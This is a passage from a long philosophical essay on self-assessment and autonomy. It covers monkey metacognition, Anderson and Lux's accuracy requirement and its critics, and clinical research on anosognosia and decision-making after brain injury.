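Proust has several replies. When experimenters withheld rewards until the monkeys had completed ten trials, the monkeys responded as before, so they weren't just following the reward from the last trial. In rats, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, varied with how likely the animal was to classify a stimulus correctly, and the expected reward couldn't explain this. Capuchin monkeys can learn to sort stimuli into two categories and a middle one. Unlike rhesus monkeys, though, they don't use their uncertainty to decline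 difficult trials, even when mistakes lead to long timeouts, so declining seems to take more than learning which stimuli fall in the middle.

This is good evidence that some animals' brains track the chance of success separately from the size of the reward. It doesn't show that the animal is representing anything about itself. The psychologist Josef Perner suggests that a monkey may decline because it judges the trial to be difficult. That judgement depends on the monkey's abilities, but then "this room is hot" depends on the speaker's body, and nobody calls it a judgement about oneself. Langland-Hassan thinks that Proust has no answer to this. (Hampton disagrees with Perner, at least about some cases. Hampton (2019) holds that part of monkeys' metacognition appears to rest on introspection.)

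Langland-Hassan accepts Perner's description and argues that the experiments still matter. A person can find out that she doesn't know an answer by noticing how hard the question is for her and following the rule that if a question is very hard, she should believe she doesn't know the answer. The monkey can notice how hard the question is, but it lacks the concepts needed to follow the rule.

An animal may be able to assess its own competence without having thoughts about its mind. Two monkeys might see the same picture and wait equally long, yet only one forgets it. The test is then harder for that monkey, although both see the same screen. A monkey that tracks how hard the test is for it is estimating whether it will succeed. Even if Carruthers is right about metacognition, the monkey would still be estimating its own capacity in a modest sense.

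When a toy doesn't work, human infants seem able to distinguish between their own mistake and a fault in the toy. Gweon and Schulz found that 16-month-olds ask for help more often when they are the more likely cause of the failure than when the toy is. An infant who noticed only that the toy was difficult would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Feelings nobody chooses

Another objection is that the hiker can decide to search her memory for the name, but she can't decide how confident to feel that she knows it. De Freitas describes the philosopher Hilary Kornblith as one of the main critics of the idea that people are agents in forming beliefs. Kornblith argues that even careful reflection on one's beliefs depends on processes that one neither controls nor notices, and he dismisses the supposed agency as mythology. Proust's theory strengthens the objection, since on her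 view the evaluation itself happens unconsciously and the agent is aware only of the result.

But much ordinary action is automatic in this way. When an object suddenly moves as someone reaches for it, their arm adjusts without their noticing, and Proust points out that expert typists correct errors in the same way. We still count typing as something the typist does, so an automatic process can be part of an agent's action.

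That does not show that the process is itself an action. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea thinks that a feeling of reliability often accompanies the step people take when they draw a conclusion, and that this feeling is why the conclusion seems to them to follow. He doubts that the feeling alone makes the step something the thinker does, though he thinks it is plausibly part of how people exercise agency in reasoning. The same seems true of feeling unsure about a river.

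de Freitas looks for agency on either side of the feeling. She grants that beliefs form involuntarily, but says that people still commit themselves to an inquiry, choose how to pursue it and put the results to use. Looking at something is similar. The hiker can't choose what she will see on the far bank, but she can choose to look, and for how long.

Squinting falls in between. Proust treats it as a form of agency in perception because it is a way of trying to see better, even if the person doesn't notice doing it. She doesn't count the narrowing of the pupil in bright light as metacognition, because its function is to protect the eye, not to get information. This standard is generous, since a hiker who squints at the water without realising it is acting in roughly the way the deer does when it backs out of the current. Someone who thinks that agency requires reflection would reject this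 standard.

People can also change their feelings over time. In the blog post *Metacognition*, Proust takes up the psychologist Rolf Reber's idea that people can train what he calls critical feelings, and suggests that this is what higher education is for. The guide may have spent twenty years learning to feel uneasy about the right stretches of water. He doesn't choose the unease when it comes, but it results partly from his own effort to learn.

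### Assessing the assessor

Suppose that every exercise of agency includes an assessment of one's competence, and that this assessment is itself always an exercise of agency. Then before the hiker can wade, she has to assess whether she can wade. Before she can do that, she has to assess whether she is good at judging rivers, and before that, whether she is good at judging her own judgement. Because each assessment requires another one first, she can never start wading.

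Shea describes a parallel problem about reasoning. If drawing a conclusion requires a belief that it follows from the premises, that belief looks like one more premise, and the thinker needs a further belief that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set. The philosopher Paul Boghossian tries to stop the regress by making the belief tacit, so that the thinker needn't have it in mind at the time. Shea thinks this still requires more sophisticated concepts than young children and animals have. His own solution is the feeling of reliability, which isn't a belief and so doesn't become another premise.

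For Sosa, a shot can count as a shot, and even as a skilful one, without any assessment. For the best kind of shot, Diana's estimate of the risk must come from a real ability to judge risk, but she need not have assessed that ability too, so Sosa avoids the regress. Further checks are optional, though she may hunt better if she knows, for example, that she judges distances badly when she is tired.

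Proust faces a version of the problem that is harder to avoid, because she holds that every mental action includes self-evaluation. If the evaluation were another mental action, it would have to include its own evaluation, so her theory needs it to be something simpler, and a feeling meets that need. A reader of *Metacognition* raised a related question, which Proust phrased as what selects and evaluates the strategies people use in deliberate reasoning. She mentions a proposal that a third mental system does this, but prefers to rely on trained feelings. A third system would presumably need evaluating too, whereas success and failure can correct a feeling without a further evaluator. If the hiker's confidence at fords rises and falls with how her crossings turn out, it may become quite accurate even though she has never asked whether she judges fords well.

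The two objections conflict, because critics complain that feelings of confidence merely happen to the agent, yet these feelings can stop the regress only if they do merely happen. Anyone who thinks that all agents assess themselves therefore has to accept that some of these assessments simply occur. The alternative is to hold that assessing is always something one does, and to accept that some actions go ahead without it.

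### Feeling unsure, finding out and choosing

Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions*, distinguishes an epistemic feeling from the thought about oneself and the mental action it may lead to. A person asked whether she knows the capital of Peru may say "yes" because she feels that she knows it, before "Lima" has come to mind. Or she may keep searching for the name without thinking about her memory at all. Of the three, the feeling is least like an exercise of agency. Like the hiker's dread at the sight of the water, it doesn't come from trying, though there may be good reason to heed it.

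Seeking evidence about oneself is much more plausibly something an agent does. If the hiker wades out to her knees, stands there for a minute and comes back, she does this intentionally and for a reason, and she can do it thoroughly or carelessly. Animals certainly seek evidence about the world. Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too* describes semi-wild rhesus monkeys facing two tubes with food hidden in them. Most of the monkeys went to the gap in the middle before choosing. This suggests they were sensitive to what they didn't know, but they were looking for the food, not testing themselves. A monkey that begins a hard memory test and then gives up might learn something about its memory, but it needn't have begun the test for that reason.

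Of the three, using the result to choose is most plausibly something an agent does. Diana lowers her bow because she thinks she would miss, the infant turns to a parent to get the toy, and the monkey takes the certain food. On the standard view of action, Diana clearly acts, since she has a goal and a belief about how to pursue it. The infant and the monkey also act in this sense if they have the right kind of beliefs and desires. Even if they don't, they are agents in a weaker, goal-directed sense.

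Strictly, though, choosing is separate from self-assessment, because an agent can have an assessment of her competence without using it. Within self-assessment, the search for evidence is most clearly her own doing. If the hiker tests the current, finds it too strong for her and wades in anyway, she has exercised her agency both in finding this out and in ignoring it.

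## Does self-government require accurate self-assessment?

Anderson and Lux argue that someone who is unable to assess herself accurately loses some of her autonomy. They think philosophers have concentrated on whether people can judge which of their impulses and values are worth acting on, as Frankfurt did, and have largely ignored whether people can judge what they are able to do.

### The argument and the hurdle

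Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. An autonomous agent guides her own actions.
2. To guide an action, she has to understand how far she has the capacities it requires.
3. She therefore needs an ability to assess her own capacities, which is distinct from the ability to judge whether the action is desirable.
4. People can lose some or all of this ability, as some do after an injury to the front of the brain.
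5. So a person's autonomy diminishes to the extent that her ability to assess her capacities is impaired.

The first step is close to a definition and the fourth is a question for doctors, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Someone could accept that self-assessment helps people act successfully but deny that they need it to guide themselves.

The conclusion is also about an impaired ability to judge oneself, whereas the essay's subtitle refers to accurate self-assessment. People with a sound ability to judge themselves are sometimes wrong, and those who lack it may be right by luck. Much of the debate about the essay concerns whether autonomy requires the ability or the accuracy.

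*Philosophy, Psychiatry, and Psychology* published Anderson and Lux's essay with three commentaries and a reply. One commentary, Agich's *Seeking the Everyday Meaning of Autonomy in Neurologic Disorders*, repeats an example from the essay. To judge whether she can jump a hurdle, a person must accurately estimate both the hurdle's height and the strength of her legs, though Anderson and Lux require only "an adequate degree of precision".

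How precise a self-assessment needs to be depends on the hurdle. Suppose someone can clear 90 centimetres but thinks she can clear only 75. At a 60-centimetre hurdle her mistake makes no difference, because she still correctly concludes that she can jump it. At an 80-centimetre hurdle the same mistake makes her give up a jump she could have managed. She will also give up if she knows exactly how high she can jump but thinks the 80-centimetre hurdle is a metre high, so a self-assessment can be wrong because of a mistake about the world.

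The requirement applies to particular tasks, so a person needs a fair idea only of the abilities she is about to rely on. A hiker who knows exactly how far she can walk but overrates her strength in water meets the requirement while she is on the path, but not when she has to ford a river. This partly answers the complaint, which Christman takes seriously, that theories of autonomy demand more self-knowledge than most people have.

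### Why the facts set the standard

Anderson and Lux measure a self-assessment against the facts, even if the person had good reason to believe something else. Chadwick (2004) raises a problem for this feature of their view in *The Right Not to Know*.

Brain injury suggests a reason for having such a standard. Suppose an injury has left a chef unable to keep track of several dishes at once and unable to notice the problem. He plans to cook a wedding dinner alone. The plan seems reasonable to him because he cooked such dinners for twenty years and isn't aware that anything has changed. If autonomy required only that his beliefs be reasonable from his own point of view, his inability to notice the damage would protect his autonomy.

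One of the clinical cases in Anderson and Lux's essay is a man they call John. Murphy's *Autonomy, Experience, and Therapy* contrasts cases like his with those in which doctors can't clearly identify a neurological cause. In their reply to the commentators, *Accurate Self-Assessment, Autonomous Ignorance, and the Appreciation of Disability* (2004), Anderson and Lux accept that John's is one of the easy cases and give depression as an example of a harder one. A depressed woman who says she couldn't possibly hold down a job may be underrating herself, or she may be right, because the depression has taken away the energy she would need. To decide which, a doctor has to judge how much effort it is fair to expect of her, which is partly a question of values.

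A factual standard also raises the question of who applies it. If a person's autonomy depends on capacities she can be wrong about, a doctor with a brain scan might seem entitled to overrule her. Anderson and Lux call the worst version of this, in which doctors settle informed consent by neuroimaging, a nightmare they do not want to bring about. They deny that brain regions map simply onto degrees of autonomy. The brain is plastic, patients can recover abilities in rehabilitation, and different people may realise the same ability in different ways.

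They add that no set of scientific laws could replace the notion of assessing one's chances competently. This seems right, because a scan might help show that the hiker can't judge a current, but it couldn't show how careful she ought to be before stepping in. They are uncomfortable with the label "externalist" for this reason, although they accept that neuroscientific evidence can inform a judgement about someone's autonomy.

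Murphy prefers an external view. He thinks Anderson and Lux's cases decisively support it, because they make it hard to hold that a person is autonomous whenever things seem in order to her. But he doesn't think a normally working brain is enough for autonomy. A servile person may endorse her life only because the people with power over her have hidden every alternative from her, and her mind may still form beliefs normally. Murphy suggests that full autonomy may require both normal psychological capacities and the right surroundings in which to use them.

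### Feedback and background skill

Murphy finds little to disagree with in the essay, but he thinks it has identified a slightly different requirement from the one in its title. He suggests that autonomy requires sensitivity to feedback from the environment more than accurate self-assessment.

The chef's wedding dinner illustrates the difference. Half the dishes burn and he forgets the rest. If nobody had told him about his injury, anyone in his position might have made the same mistake that evening. His response the next morning sets him apart, rather than his initial false belief, because he blames the waiters and offers to cook for another wedding on the same terms.

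Anderson and Lux had already given feedback an important role in their account. They rely on the neurological concept of executive function, which covers abilities such as anticipating, planning, starting and monitoring an action, detecting errors and correcting oneself. Agich reports that they think these abilities involve basic feedback mechanisms and broadly match the capacities people associate with autonomy.

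Agich objects mostly to Anderson and Lux's wording. To him, "accurate self-assessment" sounds like an intellectual achievement of the kind philosophers have demanded ever since "Know thyself". Anderson and Lux mean something that usually happens without explicit or conscious thought, and they call it "mundane". Agich thinks this is exactly the right word, but that the rest of their terminology suggests otherwise. He sees these capacities as belonging to an intact, embodied agent who is active in the world, and he hesitates to call them capacities of the mind at all.

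The hiker shows this sort of competence when she steps over a narrow ditch without breaking her stride and walks round a wide one, though she might not be able to say how far she can jump. Proust's procedural metacognition is similar, in that feelings guide behaviour without any thought about one's own mind.

If Agich is right about what the requirement amounts to, many animals may meet it. The deer that feels the current and backs out is monitoring and correcting what it does. This doesn't refute Anderson and Lux, because they present self-assessment as one requirement of autonomy among others. The deer would still lack the ability Frankfurt describes to step back from its impulses. But if deer do meet the self-assessment requirement, it can't be what makes persons more autonomous than deer.

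In their reply, Anderson and Lux say that all three commentaries showed them they need to distinguish their requirement from a much less plausible one, that an autonomous person have no false beliefs about her capacities. Their requirement, they explain, concerns knowing facts about oneself, even facts relevant to the task, much less than being able to incorporate what is available. Facts that a person can state matter only insofar as they bear on her understanding of what she is about to do. This answers Agich and brings their position close to Murphy's.

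Sensitivity to feedback on an attempt isn't enough, because that feedback arrives only once the attempt has begun. A hiker deciding whether she can leap across a gorge needs an estimate beforehand, and she can base it only on other things, such as shorter jumps she has made and how tired she is. Anderson and Lux's list of abilities covers this, since it includes anticipation as well as error detection. "Sensitivity to feedback" covers it only if feedback includes what she has learned from earlier attempts and from other people.

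### The couple who decline a test

Chadwick thinks the account may suit psychiatry and brain injury but doubts that it holds for autonomy in general. She describes a couple who decide not to take a genetic test, knowing that the result would bear on their chances of having children, or of having children without a particular disorder. She says their self-assessment is clearly inaccurate and asks whether their autonomy is compromised.

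If the couple have no family history of any such disorder, declining might be reasonable from their point of view, but Anderson and Lux have ruled out reasonableness as the measure. Chadwick adds that as genetic testing improves, people will have more such facts to be wrong about. On a strict reading of the essay, people could become less autonomous just because a laboratory had developed a new test.

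The couple may not be wrong about anything. Suppose one person in 25 carries the gene for some disorder, and a child has a one in four chance of the disorder if both parents are carriers and no chance otherwise. Both partners are carriers in one couple out of 625, so the risk for a child of an untested couple is one in 2,500. If they decline the test and estimate the risk at one in 2,500, they are well calibrated. But given their actual genes, the risk is either one in four or zero, so their estimate is wrong either way. Requiring them to match that risk seems too strict, because every untested couple would fail. A couple who say "we don't know, and we have decided not to find out" understand their situation fairly well.

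Chadwick considers the reply that genetic information differs from a diagnosis because it is only predictive and probabilistic. She leaves that question open, because her concern is that the couple refuse relevant information. She compares them with people in the past who knew little about reproduction and assumed that a childless couple's infertility must be due to the woman. Chadwick agrees with Anderson and Lux that autonomy is compatible with making mistakes, and it even requires the freedom to make them. But it would look rather different, she says, if a man today still assumed that the woman must be the infertile one without trying to find out.

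The two men in this comparison hold the same false belief, but the modern one has evidence available and doesn't use it. If he seems less autonomous, this is the reason, since his belief is no less accurate than the other man's.

Anderson and Lux reply first that their requirement is specific to tasks, so genetic facts matter only if they bear on something the person intends to do. This rules out most of anyone's genome, but not the facts that matter to the couple, who may intend to have a child, and Anderson and Lux concede that Chadwick's point goes deeper. Their better answer is that the couple have the ability to take in a test result and change their plans accordingly, and choose not to use it on this occasion. The chef has no such choice, since he can't take in the evidence even when food is burning in front of him.

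### Is it incoherent to choose ignorance?

Some bioethicists hold that the couple's choice undermines their autonomy, even though nothing is wrong with their abilities. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, discusses this claim using the case of a father and son, Francis and George, who may both have inherited the gene for Huntington disease. George wants to take the test, but Francis would rather not know. If George has the gene, Francis has it too, and George would find it hard to keep this from him.

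People who defend Francis's wish usually appeal to respect for his autonomy. Rosamond Rhodes objects that if his right to determine his own course rests on autonomy, autonomy can't also justify his not determining it. Phillipa Malpas argues that autonomy demands that people exercise their reason, which surely involves seeking relevant genetic information. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood make the strongest claim, that such information is necessary for autonomous decisions. They say that someone who doesn't know whether she is likely to live for five more years or twenty-five can't plan the rest of her life rationally, and that some of her priorities will be self-defeating. On their view, choosing not to know resembles selling oneself into slavery, because the choice may be free but it destroys the freedom of later ones.

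Bortolotti rejects the charge without defending a right not to know. She agrees with Harris and Keywood that Francis's preference shouldn't override every other consideration, including George's interests. She argues only that it is coherent to defend Francis's choice by appealing to autonomy. In her view, the core of autonomy is self-authorship, which means setting goals and making choices that fit one's own beliefs, desires and values. Information about one's prospects makes a plan more feasible, but a person can author a plan that is going to fail.

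She illustrates this with two versions of a story about a woman, Gina. In one, Gina learns that a medical condition has made her infertile, and she starts to save for treatment. If she had never found out, her plan to have children would have been less likely to succeed, but it would have been just as much her own. In the other version, Gina plans to become a mother because everyone around her expects it. If she looked at her wishes more closely, she would find that she has no strong desire for children and is happy as she is. Her ignorance in this case is about her own mind, and it undermines her authorship of the plan.

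Bortolotti also mentions a talented pianist who doesn't realise how severe his arthritis is becoming. He dreams of making a living as a performer, though he may not succeed. She thinks he still shapes his own life. Her view directly challenges Anderson and Lux, since the pianist misjudges exactly the capacity his plan requires.

Bortolotti's distinction between knowing one's prospects and knowing one's own mind is harder to maintain than these cases suggest. One of her examples of knowledge that matters for authorship comes from hiring research in which participants marked down overweight applicants who were as qualified as the others. A manager who learns that she does this can correct for it, so that her choices fit her values better. But she has also learned that she is worse at judging applicants than she thought, which is a fact about her competence. So even on Bortolotti's account,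 misjudging one's competence at making decisions can damage authorship, though misjudging one's manual skill may not.

This helps to explain why the brain injury cases are so persuasive. The pianist has lost some movement in his fingers but can still plan and revise his career. The chef's injury has damaged his abilities to plan, monitor himself and notice mistakes. When he overrates these, he is wrong about the abilities he uses to govern himself.

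Bortolotti also gives accuracy some weight. She writes that people make sense of their lives by telling stories about themselves, and that friends and family help keep these stories close to the truth. When a person's story departs widely from reality, their predictions fail, which compromises their decisions. So Bortolotti seems to accept that someone could be wrong about themselves so persistently that their autonomy suffered, but she denies that a single missing fact, even an important one, has this effect.

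Francis presumably declines the test because he expects that a bad result would spoil the years he has left, and this expectation is itself an assessment of what he could cope with. The studies that Bortolotti cites suggest that distress after a bad result usually stays within the normal range and fades, and that some people find knowing easier than wondering, so Francis may be underrating his ability to cope. His choice not to know looks well governed if he would reconsider on hearing about these studies, and less so if nothing anyone told him could make a difference, even though he would be declining the same test for the same stated reason.

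### Self-government or only success?

The second step of Anderson and Lux's argument is that a person has to understand her capacities in order to guide her actions. Bortolotti's example of the pianist suggests that a person needs this understanding to succeed, but not to guide her actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that governing oneself does not guarantee good opportunities, and it would be odd if bad luck alone could make someone less autonomous.

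Suppose two hikers each come to a different ford. The first has a map that wrongly marks the water as knee-deep. She could easily cross knee-deep water, so she wades in, but the river is chest-deep in the middle and she can't cross it. The second hiker has lost her footing at each of the last four rivers and blamed bad luck every time. She still gives herself a 95% chance of crossing any ford, and she is right about this one because it happens to be shallow.

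An accuracy requirement favours the wrong hiker. The second hiker has judged correctly whether she can cross and the first has not. As the hurdle example shows, it makes no difference that the first hiker's mistake was about the river and not her legs. Yet she will notice when the water passes her knees, realise that the map is wrong and turn back, whereas the second hiker would have waded into the same river just as readily and kept going.

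Both hikers want to reach their huts, and wading is worth doing only if it gets them there. The first hiker's aim controls what she does, since she would stop wading if it no longer served that aim. The second would wade whether or not it served hers. She is like a driver whose steering wheel has come loose on a straight road. The car is going where she wants, but she isn't steering it. She lacks some of the guidance that Anderson and Lux mean by autonomy. Her problem can't just be a lack of success, since she reaches the hut.

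A defender of self-authorship could reply that the crossing is entirely the second hiker's own, because she chose her goal, endorses it and is acting on it. It is her own in that sense, and if autonomy is only authorship, Anderson and Lux's argument fails. But someone who can't adjust her plan to anything that happens controls only part of her life. Bortolotti herself quotes, with apparent approval, Matteo Mameli's account, on which choosing a life plan requires skills for pursuing different plans with some chance of success.

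Other theorists count even the first hiker's mistake as a loss of autonomy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Suzy Killmister divides autonomy into four dimensions, the second of which concerns agency. A person can fall short in this dimension by failing to do what she intends because of a false belief. The first hiker fits this description, since she intended to cross and didn't. But if every false belief that spoils a plan reduces autonomy, a misprinted railway timetable reduces the autonomy of everyone who misses a train because of it. Killmister's classification may still be useful for describing where an action went wrong, but it doesn't help to separate self-government from success.

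It might also matter how the first hiker came by her belief. Jovchevski, in *False Beliefs and the Epistemic Conditions for Autonomy*, asks whether a false belief can make an action non-autonomous just by being false, or only because of how the agent acquired it. If the map is wrong because of a printer's error, only the hiker is directing her actions. If a rival altered it to keep her away from the hut, someone else is partly directing her, although she believes the same thing about the river and wades in just as confidently. Her belief is equally false in both cases, so inaccuracy can't explain the threat to her autonomy in the second, which comes from the rival's control over her.

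Healthy people often resemble the first hiker more than the second. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Know Thy Self*, the psychologist David Dunning points out that people aren't always to blame for knowing themselves badly. Colleagues find it hard to give honest criticism, for example, and few people see the full range of human skill to compare with their own. An employee whose manager has praised every report for ten years may greatly overrate her writing. If she would revise that opinion after reading one frank review, her ability to assess herself is sound, but she lacks evidence. Murphy's suggestion that autonomy also depends on one's surroundings would explain why something still seems to have gone wrong in her case.

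An accurate belief about one's own limits isn't enough for self-government. *Shades of grey*, an article on alcohol-related brain damage, cites a qualitative study suggesting that some patients with frontal brain injuries may be aware of their deficits in the abstract but struggle to use this awareness when they make real decisions. Such a patient could truthfully say that he can't manage money and then sign for a loan. According to *Autonomies in Interaction*, clinicians allow for something like this when they assess a patient's capacity to decide about treatment, by testing whether she appreciates her own situation separately from whether she understands the information.

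### What responsiveness has to include

The most defensible version of the requirement is therefore that an agent be able to respond to evidence about what she can do, both in deciding whether to act and in correcting herself once she has begun. The misled hiker, the employee and the couple who decline the test meet this requirement, but the chef and the hiker who never learns do not.

Accuracy still matters. A person who revised her opinion of her strength every morning after reading her horoscope would not be responding to evidence, because horoscopes have no connection with how strong she is. The ability to assess oneself is the ability to be right more often than one would be by guessing or refusing to change one's mind. Anderson and Lux were therefore right to bring in the facts, but a person can have this ability and still get some estimates wrong.

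Self-government takes more than sensitivity to evidence about one's abilities. Suppose a hiker loses all faith in herself after one stumble and regains it at the first compliment. If sensitivity were the only requirement, she would be a model of self-government, yet the people around her can push her in any direction they like. To govern herself, she has to weigh what she hears and sometimes ignore it.

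The ability to respond to evidence also has to be one that she could actually use, since we could say of anyone that she would change her mind if the evidence were good enough. The man who still blames his wife for their infertility might change his mind if a doctor showed him the results, but if he avoids every doctor, this ability does very little to guide him. Francis also avoids evidence, but only on one question, and he knows that he is doing it and can say why. The line between them is not sharp, and someone who treated every question about himself as Francis treats this one would be hard to tell apart from someone who had lost the ability.

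It is also unclear how quickly someone has to learn from failure. Most people excuse a failure or two before they revise their opinion of themselves, and a hiker who revises hers after a third fall differs from one who never does. Anderson and Lux can accept this because they hold that autonomy diminishes by degrees. But a doctor deciding whether the chef may go home and live alone has to answer yes or no.

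## What does brain injury show about autonomy?

After a brain injury, a hypothetical chef can no longer keep track of several dishes, but he wants what he wanted before and is as sure of himself as ever. He has lost deficit awareness, the recognition of an impairment and of what it prevents. Doctors call its pathological absence anosognosia. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, report poor self-awareness in 30–50% of people with moderate to severe acquired brain injury, which includes damage from strokes, tumours and lack of oxygen as well as blows to the head. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side from a recent stroke have anosognosia.

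People with brain injuries are often aware of some impairments but not others. They tend to judge their physical abilities more accurately than their thinking and behaviour, so a man may know that his leg is weak but not that his judgement is impaired. *Impaired Self-Awareness After Traumatic Brain Injury*, a clinical handbook chapter, also reports that over a quarter of people in early recovery from moderate or severe injuries rate their mental abilities as better than before the injury.

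These patients probably provide the closest thing to a test of Anderson and Lux's claim that people who can't assess their own capacities lose some autonomy. The test is imperfect because an injury seldom damages only awareness. Sigala and colleagues cite a review in which 12 of 15 studies linked poor awareness to poor executive function. When such a patient makes a bad decision, it can be hard to tell which impairment caused it.

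### Knowing, noticing and anticipating

Crosson and colleagues divided awareness into a pyramid of three levels. Suppose a man with a poor memory after an injury does his own shopping. He has intellectual awareness, the base of the pyramid, if he knows that his memory is bad and that this makes shopping harder. He has emergent awareness if he notices the problem as it happens, for example when he realises in the shop that he can't remember what he came for. He has anticipatory awareness, the top level, if he sees before leaving home that he will forget, and writes a list. Mahoney, Alvarado and Mendonca (2025), in *Interrater Reliability of the Occupational Therapy Anticipatory Awareness Test*, use the shopping list as their example of anticipatory awareness.

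A patient can have the first kind of awareness without the third. When a therapist asks the man about his memory, he truthfully answers that it is terrible, but an hour later he goes shopping without a list. The therapist's question reminded him of the problem. To write a list, he would have to remember the problem without a prompt, recognize that it affects this errand, and interrupt what he is already doing. Sigala and colleagues explain that intellectual awareness depends mainly on memory for facts, whereas the other two levels need executive control. An injury to the front of the brain can therefore spare intellectual awareness while damaging the other two.

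The opposite can happen too. Another man notices in the shop that he has forgotten what he came for, but a week later he tells his therapist that his memory is fine. Agnew and Morris's Cognitive Awareness Model, which allows for both men's problems, holds that people store beliefs about their abilities, compare these with how they are doing now, and revise them when the two don't match. If the comparison fails, the patient never notices his mistakes, whereas if the revision fails, he notices each one but learns nothing lasting from it. Either fault could leave him with what Mograbi and colleagues call a "petrified self", a picture of himself that no longer changes. Nobody has yet worked out how much each fault contributes after brain injury.

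The second man doesn't fit the pyramid, because Crosson and colleagues held that nobody can notice a problem as it happens without first knowing about the impairment. Toglia and Kirk later dropped the fixed order. They think that stored self-knowledge and monitoring during a task influence each other, but that a person can have one without the other, and that a patient's awareness varies with how familiar and complex the task is. Evidence from stroke patients supports this view. According to *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, some deny that they are paralysed while their actions show that they have registered it.

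### Measuring awareness

Most researchers measure awareness by asking the patient and someone who knows him to rate the same abilities, and subtracting one total from the other. For example, Bandiera, Villalobos and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability*, used a questionnaire with 13 items, each scored from 1 ("can't do") to 5 ("can do with ease"). They counted a patient as having low awareness if he rated himself at least five points higher than his relative did.

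This method assumes that the relative's ratings are correct. Suppose a patient gives himself 52 and his wife gives him 46, and he is therefore classed as having low awareness. If she filled in the form after a bad week and marked two items one point too harshly, the difference should have been four, and he should have been classed as aware. According to the handbook chapter, relatives can err in both directions. Early on, they may deny or not yet know how disabled the patient is, and later the strain of caring for him may lead them to exaggerate his disability. Clinicians are less involved, but they may not know what he was like before and seldom see him at home. Patients also have reasons to understate their difficulties, since admitting to them could delay their discharge or their return to driving.

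Mistakes can also cancel out in the total. A patient who overrates his memory and underrates his patience by the same amount gets a difference of zero, just like someone with perfect awareness. A doctor can learn something about calibration from the total but very little about discrimination, because it doesn't show which tasks the patient misjudges.

Another approach compares a patient's predictions with his performance. In the test Mahoney and colleagues studied, the patient sorts three medications for the week and puts away four household objects. The therapist asks him beforehand how hard this will be and where he expects trouble, and asks during the task how it is going. Ten therapists scored recordings of three patients and agreed closely, with a coefficient of at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. But that figure is for the average of ten raters, and a clinic usually has one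 rater. Three patients are also too few to show how well the test works in general, and agreement between raters doesn't show that the scores predict what happens at home.

The questions may make patients look more aware than they are. The shopper with the bad memory might do well on this test because the therapist asks him what he fails to ask himself at his front door.

Some experiments avoid this by inferring a patient's confidence from his choices, as Hampton did with monkeys. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* (Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which stroke patients had to pick the largest circle on a screen. They could then bet three points on their answer or take one point for certain. For someone who is two-thirds sure, both options gain one point on average, so a person who wants as many points as possible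 should bet only if she is surer than that. The stroke patients scored lower on monitoring than healthy people. But the experimenters calculated this score from how often people bet, so it may partly reflect how much they like gambling.

### Safety, coping strategies and independence

Yelnik, Dekimèche and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-taking behaviour and executive functions*, reviewed the records of 108 people in a rehabilitation department after a stroke, none of whom could walk alone on admission. Thirteen of the 16 patients with anosognosia fell during their stay, compared with 12 of the other 92. After the researchers adjusted for length of stay, dependence on help, numbness and partial loss of vision, the odds of falling were still 16 times as high for patients with anosognosia. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few patients (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 106.7).

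Unawareness could cause a fall when, for example, a man who doesn't realise that his leg won't hold him gets up to fetch a glass of water. The records didn't consistently give the causes of the falls, so nobody knows how many happened this way. Patients who fell had also stayed 122 days on average, compared with 49 for the rest, which gave them longer to fall and gave the staff longer to diagnose anosognosia. Adjusting for length of stay may not have removed this problem entirely. But patients who had lost some of their language were not significantly more likely to fall, so having just any serious symptom doesn't seem to be enough to raise the risk.

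Poor awareness is also associated with worse outcomes long after patients leave hospital. The handbook chapter describes a study of clients of a rehabilitation programme about two and a half years after their injuries. The odds of being employed were a quarter as high for clients with very poor awareness as for more aware clients. For example, if half of the more aware clients had jobs, about a fifth of those with very poor awareness would. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the injury, cognitive impairment and whether the person had worked before.

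Sigala and colleagues report that patients with poor insight make less use of compensatory strategies, such as lists and diaries, and are less independent in daily life. One explanation is that they see no need for a list. Another is that the injury has damaged their ability to plan, which makes them worse both at using lists and at judging themselves. Both explanations probably apply to many patients, but a correlation can't show how much each contributes.

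The way researchers measure awareness can create a correlation. Barcenas, Klonoff and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Awareness in Survivors of an Acquired Brain Injury*, studied 59 patients and their carers, most often spouses. When patients rated their problems as milder than the carers did, the carers reported a heavier burden. The statistical model, which also included time since injury, explained only 13% of the variation in burden. The carers supplied both the burden scores and one of the two ratings used to measure awareness, so exhausted carers who judged everything negatively would produce this result whether or not the patients understood themselves. Barcenas and colleagues conclude that increasing patients' awareness predicts a lighter burden, but they compared different families at discharge and did not track whether the burden changed as a patient's awareness improved.

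Awareness may also cause distress. In Bandiera and colleagues' sample of 60 patients, the 17 with low awareness were less anxious and depressed than the other 43. Perhaps it is upsetting to understand what one has lost. But depression also leads people to rate themselves lower, which brings a patient's self-rating closer to his relative's rating of him and may cause him to be classed as aware. To find out what awareness itself does, researchers would have to improve it in randomly chosen patients and compare them with others who had otherwise similar treatment.

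### Six men and their decisions

These studies show little about how a patient's knowledge of his deficits affects a particular decision. In *Clinical assessment of decision-making capacity in acquired brain injury with personality change*, Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues (2015) looked at this directly by interviewing six men in hospital, aged 25 to 80. The men had been injured between one and nineteen years earlier, mainly in the front of the brain, and all had a history of poor decisions. Owen, a psychiatrist, saw each man twice for an hour or two to discuss his treatment and care, and his decision to join the study. The researchers then studied the transcripts and clinical records for abilities that a person needs to decide for himself.

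The men often described their problems well. One said that he used to go all day before losing his temper and now lasted five minutes. He also remembered begging to leave hospital after his injury. The other patients couldn't walk or talk, and he could do both, so he thought he was fine. The staff eventually let him go, and he realised how bad he was only when he was at home, stuck in bed and unable to get upstairs.

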